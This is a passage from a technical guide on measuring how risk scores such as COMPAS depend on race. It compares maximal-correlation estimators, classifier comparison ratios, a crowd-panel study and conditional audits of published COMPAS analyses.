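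3. Calculate the equivalent of chi-squared/n from that table.
4. Take this number as an upper limit on ρ².

The limit holds because λ1 is only one of the components that add up to chi-squared/n, and the limit is exact when the attribute has two values. For two normally distributed variables with ρ = 0.5, the limit is 0.58. When ρ is above 0.71, the limit exceeds 1 and is therefore useless. Mary and colleagues chose it because it changes smoothly with the data, which makes it suitable as a penalty when training a model.

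The smoothing has the opposite effect, because spreading each person over a small area amounts to adding random noise to both variables, which lowers ρ. The net error depends on the width of the bumps and the spacing of the grid, and an auditor has little basis for choosing either. Giuliani and Lombardi (2025), in *Robust Non-Linear Correlations via Polynomial Regression*, also object that the method produces no codings to plot, so a reader cannot see which ages go with which scores.

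### Paired neural networks

In 2020 Vincent Grari, Sylvain Lamprier and Marcin Detyniecki replaced f and g with two neural networks, one for each variable, and trained them together to raise the correlation between their outputs. The networks can represent almost any coding, so nobody has to choose a shape in advance, but this flexibility also means they can fit noise. Because training starts from random settings, two runs on the same data can give different answers.

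The Principal Inertia Component Estimator of Hsu and colleagues finds several pairs of functions at once. One network turns the attributes into d numbers, f, and the other turns the score into d numbers, g. Training minimizes

−2 ‖C_f^(−1/2) C_fg‖ + E‖g‖².

Here C_f contains the average products of the first network's outputs with each other, and C_fg contains the average products of the first network's outputs with the second network's. The first pair of bars stands for the sum of the singular values.

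The case d = 1 shows why this works. Suppose g has the best possible shape and standard deviation c, and both outputs have mean 0. The expression is then −2cρ + c². Its minimum is −ρ² = −λ1, at c = ρ. For larger d, the minimum is minus the sum of the d largest components.

The loss determines which functions the outputs can form in combination, but not the individual principal functions. To separate these, Hsu and colleagues add a step called whitening:

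1. Subtract its mean from each output.
2. Rescale and mix each network's outputs so that they have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with one another.
3. Calculate all correlations between the two sets of outputs, and take the singular value decomposition of the result.
4. Use the singular vectors to combine the outputs into principal functions. The singular values are the estimated correlations √λ1, √λ2 and so on.

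The method fits these transformations on the training data alone and applies them unchanged to new data. Step 2 requires inverting a matrix, which can fail when two outputs are nearly identical. Training has the same problem, so the method adds a small constant there to keep the calculation stable.

### Polynomials

Giuliani and Lombardi restrict the codings much more tightly, to polynomials:

1. Choose a highest power for each variable, for example 3.
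2. Calculate the powers of each variable up to that limit and subtract their means.
3. Find the weighted sum of the first variable's powers and the weighted sum of the second's that correlate most strongly.

The third step is equivalent to canonical correlation analysis, which standard statistics packages can solve. It gives the same answer on every run, and the weights are easy to interpret. In one of Giuliani's examples, the ordinary correlation is 0.003 and the polynomial correlation is 0.887. The first variable has a weight of −0.01 on its first power and −3.24 on its square, so the relation is clearly quadratic.

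Raising the highest power never lowers the estimate, so the auditor can raise it until the gain becomes negligible. On three common fairness datasets, this happened at about the third power. For COMPAS deciles and two racial groups, the first power alone gives the Pearson correlation of 0.283. Powers up to the ninth can match any coding of the ten scores and give the table's 0.290, so stopping at any power in between gives an estimate between these two values.

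Using only low powers of the score also reduces the correlation expected by chance. With two groups and powers up to the third, the expected λ1 for unrelated data is about 3/n. For 200 people, this corresponds to a ρ of 0.12, compared with 0.21 for the ten-score table. The main risk is that low powers miss relations with sharp jumps or many turns. Each racial category needs its own yes/no variable instead of powers.

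A faster version uses powers of only one variable at a time, trying each variable in turn and keeping the higher result. It is nearly a hundred times faster because each attempt is an ordinary regression. It fails when both variables need recoding, as with points on a circle.

### How the estimators perform against known answers

Nobody knows the true ρ for real data, so researchers test estimators on artificial data, where they can calculate it. Hsu and colleagues sent five-bit strings through a channel that flipped each bit with probability 0.1. They trained their estimator on 15,000 strings. For a second test, they used 5,000 pairs of numbers, each consisting of a normally distributed value and the same value plus normal noise of equal variance.

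| Test | Source | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy channel | Network estimate | 0.8011 | 0.7942 | 0.7918 | 0.7883 |
| Noisy channel | Published true value | 0.8000 | 0.8000 | 0.8000 | 0.8000 |
| Normal data | Network estimate | 0.7007 | 0.4938 | 0.3376 | 0.2037 |
| Normal data | Published true value | 0.6977 | 0.4675 | 0.2979 | 0.2113 |

These numbers are correlations, not their squares. For normal data the exact correlations are 0.707, 0.500, 0.354 and 0.250, so the network's estimates were all too low, the last by almost a fifth. For the channel, the published true value of 0.8 is correct if zeros and ones are equally common. But in the experiment as described, ones make up a tenth of the bits, which would make the correlation 0.62. The description is probably wrong, since the estimates are so close to 0.8.

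The 0.8011 is also the best of six results for the first correlation. Hsu and colleagues tried six network sizes on the channel, and the other five gave values between 0.8226 and 0.8363. They conclude that deeper networks tend to overfit. An auditor with real data would not know the true value, so could not use it to choose among the six.

Errors can be much larger on real data. In a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the first correlation between picture and category was 0.996 on the training pictures and 0.837 on new ones. The ninth correlation was 0.993 on the training pictures and 0.487 on new ones.

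Giuliani compared the methods in 123,200 runs. The data followed eleven known relations, including a straight line, a parabola and a circle, with about 1,000 points each and sixteen levels of random noise. As a benchmark, Giuliani used the correlation between the variables after coding them to suit each relation.

The kernel density method gave values that were too low even without noise. The neural networks tended to give higher values than the other methods, and for the circle they exceeded the benchmark. Polynomials up to the fifth power gave values close to the benchmark, except for a rapidly oscillating curve, y = sin(x²), where their values were too low.

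Giuliani then ran 792,000 further tests, applying the fitted codings to new data from the same relations. The networks' advantage mostly disappeared, which suggests it came from overfitting. They kept a smaller advantage on the oscillating curve, where their flexibility helped.

The networks were also slow. Giuliani and Lombardi trained a prediction model on US census data, using a laptop without a graphics card. Training took 15 seconds with no dependence measure, 22 with the faster polynomial version, 57 with the full polynomial version and 73 with the paired networks. The order was the same on two other datasets. Variation between runs is a greater drawback for a single audit, where a minute of computing hardly matters. Across 30 random starts, the polynomial result never changed, while the networks' results fluctuated strongly.

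### Other measures of dependence

*Deep-testing* (2026) lists maximal correlation alongside several alternatives, the most familiar of which is mutual information. It is also 0 only under independence. The Linfoot correlation converts mutual information to a scale from 0 to 1. In the Broward table, the decile score carries 0.063 bits of information about whether a defendant is Black or white, out of a possible 0.97. The Linfoot correlation is 0.29, the same as ρ to two decimals.

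The maximal correlation and the Linfoot correlation can differ when dependence is strong. Hsu and colleagues compare a single cloud of points with a correlation of 0.93 to two widely separated clouds, each with an internal correlation of 0.7. Both distributions have about the same mutual information, so the Linfoot correlation is 0.93 for both. The maximal correlation of the two-cloud distribution is close to 1, because the value of either variable almost always identifies which cloud a point belongs to. The principal functions also show the difference.

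Distance correlation compares people in pairs and measures whether those far apart in age also tend to be far apart in score. It needs no search for codings, but its uncorrected estimate is also too high in small samples. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) gives a corrected version by Gábor Székely and Maria Rizzo, which can be slightly negative when there is no dependence. Kernel independence tests, such as the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, work similarly but use similarity in place of distance. A permutation test provides the p-value. Both methods suit an auditor who has a small continuous sample and only wants to know whether any dependence exists. Unlike ρ, neither gives an upper bound on how strongly a thresholded score can correlate with race.

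Wermuth (2025), in *Proper Correlation Coefficients for Nominal Random Variables*, objects to measures whose highest possible value depends on group sizes. Wermuth's example is a table of Christians, Jews and Muslims in Germany, Poland and Czechia. Almost all of the Muslims live in Germany, but Cramér's V is only 0.13. Maximal correlation, calculated from the same counts, is 0.19. Wermuth proposes measures that can reach 1 whatever the group sizes, with confidence intervals and a test of independence for one of them. They address the earlier problem that φ stays low for a small group however a tool treats it. However, an auditor using them could not rely on the data-processing inequality, and Wermuth leaves out yes/no variables, which many audits use.

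### Choosing an estimator

The sample sizes below are rough judgments based on the chance levels and experiments above, not established limits.

| Data | People | Estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Racial categories and deciles | Enough for an expected count of 5 in every cell | Table with a permutation test |
| Exact age or raw score, compared with a yes/no trait or another number | A few hundred or more | Polynomials up to the second or third power |
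| Two continuous variables with jumps or many turns | Several thousand | Kernel density estimate |
| Many attributes at once | Tens of thousands | Paired networks, using only held-out results |

An auditor who uses a kernel density estimate can get ρ directly from a singular value decomposition of the gridded density, along with codings to plot. The auditor doesn't need the chi-squared limit, which mainly helps in training models. With polynomials, a held-out sample is the best way to check whether a higher power captures a real pattern or only noise.

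The table is sufficient for race and COMPAS deciles. For age, the auditor can compare powers of the corrected exact ages with the decile score, without choosing a cutoff for "young".

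## Comparing several classifiers

The maximal correlation between race and COMPAS decile scores is 0.290, but without an accepted threshold it is hard to call that high or low. An auditor can compare it with the value for another model on the same people. Other models are usually easy to find. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) cites research on "model multiplicity", the finding that almost any prediction problem has several equally accurate models. If two models make about the same number of mistakes, a court could choose the one whose output depends less on race.

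Hsu and colleagues used principal inertia components to compare COMPAS with three other models. Their experiment is a useful precedent, but it measures how strongly each model's output depends on three characteristics of the defendant, which do not include race.

### The experiment

Hsu and colleagues started with the 7,214 people in ProPublica's two-year file and kept each person's charge severity, number of prior crimes and age category. They trained three models to predict reoffending from this data: a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability; a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees; and a neural network. The fourth model was COMPAS, a black box for which they had only the scores.

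They numbered the scores from 0 to 9 and grouped them into low (0 to 2), medium (3 to 6) and high (7 to 9), so that all four models would put similar shares of people in each class. These levels differ from those of the COMPAS maker, which counts a score of 4 on the usual scale from 1 to 10 as low, while here it is medium.

Three output classes allow two components. Hsu and colleagues used their paired neural networks to estimate both components between the three inputs and each model's output. The first version of their paper, from 2018, gives these values for test data, and the squares are calculated from them.

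| Model | First value | Second value | Squares | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.692 | 0.342 | 0.48 and 0.12 | 63.2% |
| Random forest | 0.914 | 0.733 | 0.84 and 0.54 | 68.5% |
| Logistic regression | 0.986 | 0.918 | 0.97 and 0.84 | 69.5% |
| Neural network | 0.966 | 0.870 | 0.93 and 0.76 | 68.9% |

The paper calls the values principal inertia components, but they appear to be unsquared correlations, as do its results on artificial data. If so, λ1 for COMPAS is 0.48, not 0.69.

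The accuracy column favors the three models trained on Broward County's own outcomes, because COMPAS was not trained on them. The models' training data also contained too many reoffenders, as did the test data. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports a smaller gap on the COMPAS data, with 68% accuracy for a logistic regression and 65% for COMPAS.

### How the ratio compares two models

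Two equally accurate models can differ in what their outputs convey. For example, one might use the inputs to separate low from medium scores, while the other uses them to separate medium from high. Hsu and colleagues designed a ratio to detect such differences.

Take any coding h of the three classes, with mean 0 and variance 1, and write r² for the share of its variance that the inputs account for. If h is the model's first principal function, r² is λ1, and if h is the second, r² is λ2. Any other coding is a mixture of the two with weights α1 and α2, whose squares add up to 1, and then

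r² = α1² λ1 + α2² λ2.

For COMPAS, r² therefore lies between 0.12 and 0.48, whatever the coding. The ratio of model 1 to model 2 is the largest value of r² under model 1 divided by r² under model 2, over all codings h. Nobody has to search for it, because it is the square of the largest singular value of the matrix

M = Λ1^(1/2) G1ᵀ D G2 Λ2^(−1/2).

Each column of G1 holds the values of one of model 1's principal functions for the three classes, and G2 holds the same for model 2. The diagonal of D holds the class shares, and the diagonals of Λ1 and Λ2 hold the models' components. The middle part, G1ᵀ D G2, converts a coding in terms of model 2's functions into one in terms of model 1's. The outer parts weight each function by how well the inputs recover it.

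A ratio above 1 means the inputs recover some coding better under model 1 than under model 2. The reverse ratio can also be above 1, for a different coding, so comparing two models requires both ratios.

The components alone bound the ratio. The coding that the inputs recover worst under COMPAS has an r² of 0.117. Under the neural network, the same coding has an r² of at least 0.757, the network's smaller component, so the ratio of network to COMPAS is at least 6.5. It cannot exceed 8.0, which is the network's larger component, 0.933, divided by 0.117. The ratio of COMPAS to the network lies between 0.51 and 0.63, which agrees with Hsu and colleagues' report that the ratios are small whenever COMPAS is model 1.

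The test values are harder to reconcile with another of their results, that the neural network has the largest ratios of the three trained models. Both of the logistic regression's components are larger than the network's. By the same reasoning, the ratio of logistic regression to network must be at least 1.11, while the reverse ratio can be at most slightly below 1.11. The later version of the paper may have used different estimates, since it averages over ten random splits of the data.

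### A low value mostly reflects other inputs

Hsu and colleagues conclude that COMPAS behaves like a noisier channel than the other models, and they attribute this to its use of other attributes. This explanation is correct and accounts for most of the result.

Suppose a tool flags everyone with more than two prior crimes. The number of priors determines the output, so the maximal correlation between inputs and output is exactly 1. The same is true of every model computed from the three inputs alone, however accurate its predictions. The logistic regression, the random forest and the neural network should all have scored 1 on both components, unless their classes were partly random. The forest's second value of 0.733 therefore falls short of 1 mainly because of estimation error. This is probably because a forest's output jumps abruptly between neighboring inputs, which makes it hard for a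 neural network to reproduce from limited data.

There is no reason to expect COMPAS to score 1. In an article in the AI Incident Database, equivant states that the tool predicts from six data points, not the 137 it collects. The documentation that Rudin and colleagues studied indicates that the general score uses 26 questionnaire items. The counts may refer to different things, since one subscale combines several items, but both sets include inputs other than charge, priors and age. The experiment also reduced age to a category, so even a tool based only on exact age and priors would have scored below 1.

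These values do not measure dependence on race. A tool that flagged every Black defendant and nobody else would have a low value, because charge, priors and age category predict race poorly. Flagging people by their number of priors would give the maximum value, although the dependence on race might be modest.

The data-processing inequality implies that a model computed from the experiment's three inputs cannot depend on race more strongly than those inputs do together. An auditor could measure that limit once and apply it to the forest, the logistic regression and the network. This limit does not apply to COMPAS, because its other inputs may carry more information about race.

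### Two problems with the theorem

The matrix M contains a single set of class shares, so the theorem holds only if both models put the same share of people in each class. The error is small when the shares are similar, but when they are very different the formula can show a difference between the models where none exists. Suppose two yes/no tools have flags that are equally correlated with the inputs, but one flags half of all people and the other a fifth. A yes/no output has only one coding, apart from its sign, so the true ratio is 1. The formula gives 1.56 with the first tool's shares in D and 0.64 with the second's.

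The other problem is the definition of accuracy. Hsu and colleagues define the accuracy of a coding as one minus half the smallest mean squared error between the coding and any function of the inputs. If that function can have any variance, the accuracy is (1 + r²)/2. They then restate the definition for functions with variance 1, which makes the accuracy r. Their proof uses r². The three versions rank codings in the same order but give very different ratios. The ratios below are for the coding that the inputs recover worst under COMPAS, with the network's r² at its minimum of 0.757.

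| Version of accuracy | Network | COMPAS | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1 + r²)/2 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 1.6 |
| r | 0.87 | 0.34 | 2.5 |
| r² | 0.76 | 0.12 | 6.5 |

Only the last version matches the squared singular value in the theorem. Putting correlations into Λ1 and Λ2 without squaring them also gives the wrong answer, about 2.5 to 2.8 instead of 6.5 to 8.0.

### Scores and reoffending within each race

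In the first version of the paper, Hsu and colleagues address race only by plotting the principal functions separately for Black and white defendants. They read the plots as showing that COMPAS scores do not match actual reoffending for white defendants.

ProPublica's counts don't support that reading. With a threshold of 5, φ between a high score and reoffending is

(1,139 × 505 − 349 × 461) / √(1,488 × 966 × 1,600 × 854) = 0.30

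for white defendants. The same calculation gives 0.28 for Black defendants. Neither is impressive, but the score is at least as closely related to reoffending among white defendants as among Black ones. The difference of 0.02 is within what chance could produce. With the corrected percentages from Barenstein, both values are about 0.27.

The mismatch between the share of defendants who scored high and the share who reoffended isn't specific to white defendants either. In the uncorrected file, 35% of white defendants scored high and 39% reoffended. The mismatch was larger among Black defendants, of whom 59% scored high and 51% reoffended.

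The plots may reflect a real relationship between the three inputs and the scores in each group. But a principal function of the inputs shows which defendants tend to get which scores, not whether the scores predict reoffending.

### A ratio for race

The simplest way to compare classifiers in an audit is to use their outputs on the same people, so that the racial mix and the outcomes are the same for every model. The auditor tabulates race against each model's output, calculates ρ from each table, and also reports the share of people each model flags. If the outputs are yes/no, the thresholds should be set so that the models flag about the same share, because φ depends on it.

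This comparison is complete when there are only two racial groups, but with more groups, two models can have the same ρ and still treat the groups very differently. We can show this by adding a second tool to the earlier example of 90 people in three groups of 30.

| | First tool: low, medium, high | Second tool: low, medium, high |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 17, 8, 5 | 15, 6, 9 |
| Group 2 | 8, 14, 8 | 6, 18, 6 |
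| Group 3 | 5, 8, 17 | 9, 6, 15 |

Both tools have ρ = 0.4, with components of 0.16 and 0.04. They also have the same chi-squared and Cramér's V. But the first tool mainly gives group 1 low scores and group 3 high ones, whereas the second mainly gives group 2 middle scores.

Hsu and colleagues' ratio can detect the difference if it runs over codings of race instead of codings of the output. This is an adaptation made here, not a published method. For a coding f of race with mean 0 and variance 1, let R(f) be the share of its variance that a model's output accounts for, so that the largest possible R(f) is λ1. The adapted ratio is the largest value of R(f) under model 1 divided by R(f) under model 2. The calculation is the same as before with race in the place of the output:

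1. Calculate the components and the principal functions of race for each model.
2. Put the functions of race in the columns of two matrices, F1 and F2, and the racial shares on the diagonal of D.
3. Calculate Λ1^(1/2) F1ᵀ D F2 Λ2^(−1/2).
4. Square its largest singular value.

In the example, the coding that contrasts group 1 with group 3 has R(f) = 0.16 under the first tool and 0.04 under the second. For the coding that contrasts group 2 with the other two groups, the values are reversed. Each tool therefore has a pattern of dependence that is four times as strong as under the other tool. Comparing only ρ would miss this difference because ρ is the same for both tools.

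This version doesn't assume equal class shares. The codings are functions of race, and the racial shares are identical because the classifiers all score the same people. The outputs can have different numbers of classes, so an auditor can compare a decile score with a three-level one.

The ratio can still be infinite or unreliable when the second model has a zero or very small component. A yes/no output has only one component, so with three racial groups there is always some coding of race that the output gives no information about. The ratio is then infinite for almost any competitor with more than two output values, because its denominator is zero. Small nonzero components cause a milder problem. In the table of six racial categories by ten COMPAS scores, λ2 is 0.003, about what chance alone would produce, so a ratio with λ2 in the denominator would be mostly noise.

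With many groups, it is safer to choose a few contrasts in advance, such as Black defendants against everyone else or Hispanic against white defendants. The ratio for a single contrast is one squared correlation divided by another, with no maximization.

### COMPAS against a panel of untrained people

*The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared COMPAS with people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. COMPAS and the recruits had similar accuracy on the same defendants.

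They took 1,000 defendants from the 7,214-person file and split them into twenty sets of fifty. Each set was judged by twenty participants, for a total of 400 participants. The participants read a short description of each defendant that gave the person's sex, age, current charge, adult convictions and juvenile charges, and predicted whether the person would commit a crime within two years. After each prediction, they were told whether it was right. They earned $1, plus $5 if their accuracy was above 65%.

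Individual participants were right about 62% of the time. The majority vote of the twenty people who judged each defendant was right 67% of the time, and COMPAS was right 65% of the time. A second version, with another 400 participants, added the defendant's race to the description, and the results did not differ significantly. Dressel and Farid also built a linear model that used only age and number of prior convictions and was about as accurate as COMPAS.

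Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2018), who work on risk assessment, objected in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*. They point out that the descriptions contained little except known risk factors, whereas a judge has to sort through much irrelevant material. They also argue that the running feedback trained the participants, and that individuals were significantly less accurate than COMPAS.

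The feedback seems to have mattered only a little. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, participants were 64% accurate on the COMPAS data with feedback and 62% without it. The point about irrelevant material is stronger, so we can learn little about judges from the study. An auditor can still treat the majority vote as a second classifier.

Holsinger and colleagues also cite the conflict between sufficiency and equal error rates. That argument is weaker when comparing the panel with COMPAS, because both judged the same people. The base rates were therefore identical and cannot by themselves explain why one predictor's racial gap is wider than the other's.

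An article in the AI Incident Database gives the error rates by race for participants who were not told the defendant's race. Converting these rates into φ also requires the racial mix and base rates of the 1,000 defendants. The calculations below assume that both match ProPublica's full file. This assumption looks sound because it reproduces the reported accuracies of 67% and 65%.

| | Majority of participants | COMPAS |
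|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, Black and white | 37.1%, 27.2% | 40.4%, 25.4% |
| False negative rate, Black and white | 29.2%, 40.3% | 30.9%, 47.9% |
| Share flagged, Black and white | 54%, 40% | 55%, 36% |
| φ of flag and race | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| The same, among people who did not reoffend | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| The same, among people who reoffended | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| φ of outcome and race, among flagged people | 0.08 | 0.07 |
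| The same, among people not flagged | 0.07 | 0.06 |

For example, the panel flagged 70.8% of Black defendants who reoffended and 37.1% of those who did not. Since 51.4% of Black defendants reoffended, the panel flagged 0.514 × 0.708 + 0.486 × 0.371, or 54%, of all Black defendants. By the formula given earlier, the 14-point gap in flag rates between Black and white defendants gives a φ of 0.14.

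The panel's flag accounts for 2.0% of the variance in race and COMPAS's flag for 3.6%, so the adapted ratio of COMPAS to the panel is 1.8. The panel and COMPAS flag nearly the same share of Black defendants. The difference comes mostly from COMPAS flagging fewer white defendants.

The panel comes closer than COMPAS to independence and separation but is slightly further from sufficiency. It also predicts reoffending slightly better within each race. Its φ with reoffending is 0.34 for Black defendants and 0.32 for white defendants, compared with 0.29 and 0.27 for COMPAS.

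COMPAS's φ is 0.19 in this subset and 0.235 in the full file, even though the scores and the threshold are the same. Comparing the panel's result with the published figure for the full file would give a ratio of 2.8 instead of 1.8. Comparing the panel and COMPAS on the same people avoids this error.

### Whether the difference is more than chance

The ratio of 1.8 compares two small numbers estimated from only 1,000 people. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that the panel and COMPAS agreed on 69.2% of the defendants, so only the other 30.8% can make their racial gaps differ. The gap is 19 points for COMPAS and 14 for the panel, a difference of 5 points. If about 850 of the 1,000 defendants are Black or white, as in the full file, the standard error of that difference is about 4 points. The data therefore can't establish that COMPAS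 depends on race more than the panel does, although the observed difference is in that direction.

A replication shows how easily such a ratio can arise. In *Do I Look Like a Criminal?*, Mallari, Tan and colleagues (2020) repeated the version without race, using the same defendants, descriptions and feedback but new participants. They report error rates for individual answers instead of majority votes, and they recalculated Dressel and Farid's results the same way. The last row uses the same base rates as before.

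| Individual answers | Dressel and Farid | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.3% | 61.7% |
| False positive rate, Black and white | 46.7%, 31.1% | 45.3%, 36.1% |
| False negative rate, Black and white | 31.1%, 42.7% | 32.2%, 42.3% |
| φ of answer and race | 0.16 | 0.12 |

The ratio of the squared correlations is 1.9, as large as the ratio of COMPAS to the panel, even though the two studies differ only in their respondents. Mallari and colleagues found no significant difference between the two studies in accuracy or in either error rate. Squaring exaggerates the contrast, because a φ a third higher gives a λ1 almost twice as high.

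People are also less stable classifiers than software. In a further experiment without feedback, Mallari and colleagues showed participants a race label and a photograph of a person of the defendant's race, sex and age. Participants expected 53.1% of defendants to reoffend, down from 54.7%, and the change came from female participants. An audit of human predictions therefore applies to one way of presenting the case, whereas COMPAS returns the same score regardless of how the case is displayed to the official.

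For two models of similar accuracy, the difference between their values of φ or ρ is easier to interpret than the ratio. The auditor should report the difference with a margin of error, which the bootstrap can provide by resampling people and keeping each person's two outputs together. Resampling separately for each model would ignore the agreement between them and usually make the margin too wide. The ratio is worth adding when there are three or more racial groups and both models' components are well above their chance levels.

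## Why published audits of COMPAS disagree once other factors are held fixed

COMPAS scores depend on race with a ρ of 0.29, but Black and white defendants in Broward County may also differ in age and in the length of their criminal records, and the scores might reflect those differences rather than race. To test this, an auditor has to compare people of different races who are alike in other respects. Several published audits attempt something like this, but their findings seem to conflict. ProPublica found that race still mattered, while a later team concluded that the score hardly used it. Much of the disagreement arises because the auditors held different things fixed or reported their results on different scales.

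### Conditional maximal correlation

X denotes the factors the auditor wants to hold fixed, such as age and number of prior offenses, and a stratum is a set of people with the same values of X. ρ(A; S | X = x) is the ordinary maximal correlation between attribute A and score S within one stratum. The conditional maximal correlation ρ(A; S | X) is the largest of these values over all strata. Equivalently, it is the largest E[f(A, X) g(S, X)] over codings f and g that each have mean 0 within every stratum and variance 1 overall. The two definitions agree because the best codings can be zero everywhere except in the stratum with the strongest dependence. The conditional maximal correlation is 0 only if score and attribute are independent in every stratum.

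Two invented cases show how much the conditional value can differ from the overall one. Each case has two groups of 100 people, and the entries are the numbers of people flagged.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First case, many priors | 60 of 80 | 15 of 20 |
| First case, few priors | 5 of 20 | 20 of 80 |
| First case, everyone | 65 of 100 | 35 of 100 |
| Second case, many priors | 20 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
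| Second case, few priors | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Second case, everyone | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

In the first case, φ between group and flag is 0.30 overall and 0 in both strata. The tool flags 75% of people with many priors and 25% of people with few, whatever their group, and group 1 has more people with many priors. In the second case, φ is 0 overall, so the tool satisfies demographic parity exactly, but the magnitude of φ is 0.41 within each stratum. The tool flags group 1 more often among people with few priors and group 2 more often among people with many, and the two differences cancel.

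The largest ρ over strata is sensitive to small strata, where a handful of people can produce a value near 1. It is better to also report the average of ρ² over strata, weighted by the number of people in each. The auditor can find the chance level of both numbers by shuffling race within each stratum and recalculating.

That chance level rises quickly with the number of strata. Three age bands, two sexes, two levels of charge and five bands of prior offenses make 60 strata. With two racial groups and ten scores, each stratum adds about 9/n to the average ρ² expected by chance. For the 5,278 Black and white defendants in the filtered file, 60 strata therefore give a chance level of roughly 0.10, higher than the 0.084 measured for COMPAS in the undivided table. Most published audits avoid this problem by assuming a shape for the relation between score and record, so their results depend partly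 on that assumption.

### What an auditor may hold fixed

Whether to hold prior arrests fixed is the most contested choice in an audit of COMPAS. Those in favor argue that a longer record predicts reoffending. Quan and colleagues found a direct link between number of priors and reoffending among Black, white and Hispanic defendants. On this view, a score should rise with the record, and an auditor who ignores the record blames the tool for a difference between the people it scored.

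The argument against holding past arrests fixed is that policing shapes both the arrest record and the outcome. Past arrests do predict future ones, but that doesn't refute the objection, because policing one group more closely would increase both.

Suppose two groups of 100 people each include 50 who have committed an offense. Police arrested 40 of the offenders in group 1 and 20 in group 2. A tool flags exactly those people with a prior arrest.

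| Held fixed | φ between group and flag |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.22 |
| Prior arrests | 0 |
| Past offending, among offenders | 0.41 |

All three figures correctly describe the same tool. Here, the groups differ in how often they have offended even when their arrest records are the same. Among people with no prior arrest, 17% of group 1 and 38% of group 2 have offended. A critic of policing would want the third figure, but an auditor can't calculate it from court data, which record arrests rather than offenses.

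Prior arrests can be both a useful predictor and a product of unequal policing, so no statistical test settles whether to hold them fixed. The same difficulty arises with other variables. Gitiaux and Rangwala (2019), in *Multi-Differential Fairness Auditor for Black Box Classifiers*, allow the auditor to leave out a feature the classifier used, such as a borrower's zip code, if it should not count in deciding who is similar. Adler and colleagues point out that discarding such a feature altogether may also discard information that is relevant to the loan and has nothing to do with race.

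The auditor can report the dependence several times, first with nothing held fixed, then with age, then with age and the current charge, and finally with the prior record as well. Readers who disagree about arrests can then find the figure they each consider relevant. If the dependence drops sharply at the last step, the conclusion depends on how one views the prior record.

### Dependence, use and cause

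Even with an agreed list of factors, a dependence measure does not show whether a tool uses race. In the first case above, the tool used only priors and flagged 65% of group 1 and 35% of group 2. A second tool could ignore priors and randomly flag 65% of group 1 and 35% of group 2. Both tools produce the same table of group against flag, so ρ and every other measure calculated from that table are also the same.

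With priors held fixed, φ falls to 0 for the first tool and stays at 0.24 in each stratum for the second, so the two can be told apart. This works only because the file records priors and because priors and group are not perfectly matched. If the first tool had used an unrecorded variable, its output would still depend on group among people with the same recorded features. If everyone in group 1 lived in one zip code and everyone in group 2 in another, no data on outputs could show whether a tool used zip code or group.

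ProPublica reported that the COMPAS questionnaire has no question about race. If an audit finds that scores depend on race among people with the same age and criminal record, the dependence may come from differences in answers missing from the public data, such as those about work or drug use.

*Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (Bénesse, Gamboa and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three ways a variable can influence an output: directly, through another variable (a "bouncing effect"), or jointly with another variable, as when the output is the product of the two. In college admissions, for example, a bouncing effect can occur when men and women apply to departments that are not equally competitive. Gender may have no direct effect on any decision, yet men and women may be admitted at different rates.

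A measure that holds the other variables fixed can rule out a direct effect of the sensitive attribute only if the recorded variables include everything relevant and the attribute has no causes that also affect the output. To establish cause without these assumptions, an auditor would need to alter the inputs and obtain new scores, which isn't possible with only a file of past scores.

### Five audits of COMPAS

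ProPublica fitted a logistic regression to the 6,172 people in its filtered file to predict who scored 5 or more. The factors were race, sex, age band, number of priors, whether the charge was a felony or a misdemeanor, and whether the person reoffended within two years. With the other factors fixed, the odds of scoring that high were 1.61 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Without adjustment, the odds ratio in the same file is 2.7.

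ProPublica summarized this result as Black defendants being 45% more likely to get a higher score. That percentage applies only to a man aged 25 to 45, charged with a felony, with no priors and no later offense. In the model, he has an 18% chance of a score of 5 or more if he is white and 26% if he is Black. With five priors, the chances are 45% and 57%, a relative difference of only 26%. ProPublica's corresponding headline figure for the violence score was 77%.

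The regression treats everyone between 25 and 45 as the same age. If Black defendants within that band are younger on average, the estimate for race will include part of the effect of age. Rudin and colleagues raised a related objection. They estimated how the COMPAS score changes with age, found that the relation was nonlinear, and subtracted the estimated age effect from the score. They concluded that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

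To measure the indirect influence of race, the method of Adler and colleagues removes information about race from the other columns before measuring the loss of accuracy. For a numerical column such as number of priors, it ranks people within each race and replaces the values at each rank with their median across races. With two groups, if the middle person has three priors in one and one prior in the other, both get two. This preserves the order within each group, but the column no longer helps to identify race.

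The method requires running the model on altered data, which was impossible with COMPAS. The audit therefore used two stand-ins, a decision tree and a support vector machine (SVM), trained to predict whether COMPAS had rated each person low, medium or high. The stand-ins had ten inputs, including race. Both matched COMPAS's rating 63% of the time. Removing race lowered accuracy by 0.24 for the tree and by 0.06 for the SVM.

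These figures are weak evidence about COMPAS. About 55% of people in the file had a low score, so always guessing "low" would be right almost as often as the stand-ins. After the removal, the tree's accuracy fell by 0.24 to 0.39, well below the 55% from always guessing "low". That drop is three times the advantage over this guess that all ten inputs together gave the tree, so it must come largely from errors caused by the altered data.

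Adler and colleagues also described the scores with 69 if-then rules, which were right 75% of the time. Race appeared in 36 of them. They then replaced the inputs with versions stripped of race wherever this barely reduced a rule's quality, and 18 rules still named race. One of these gives a low score to people who are not Black, are aged 50 or over and have at most three priors, except for certain charges. COMPAS does not ask about race, so such a rule probably uses race as a substitute for answers missing from the data. Adler and colleagues present the exercise as a demonstration of their technique, not as a definitive account of COMPAS.

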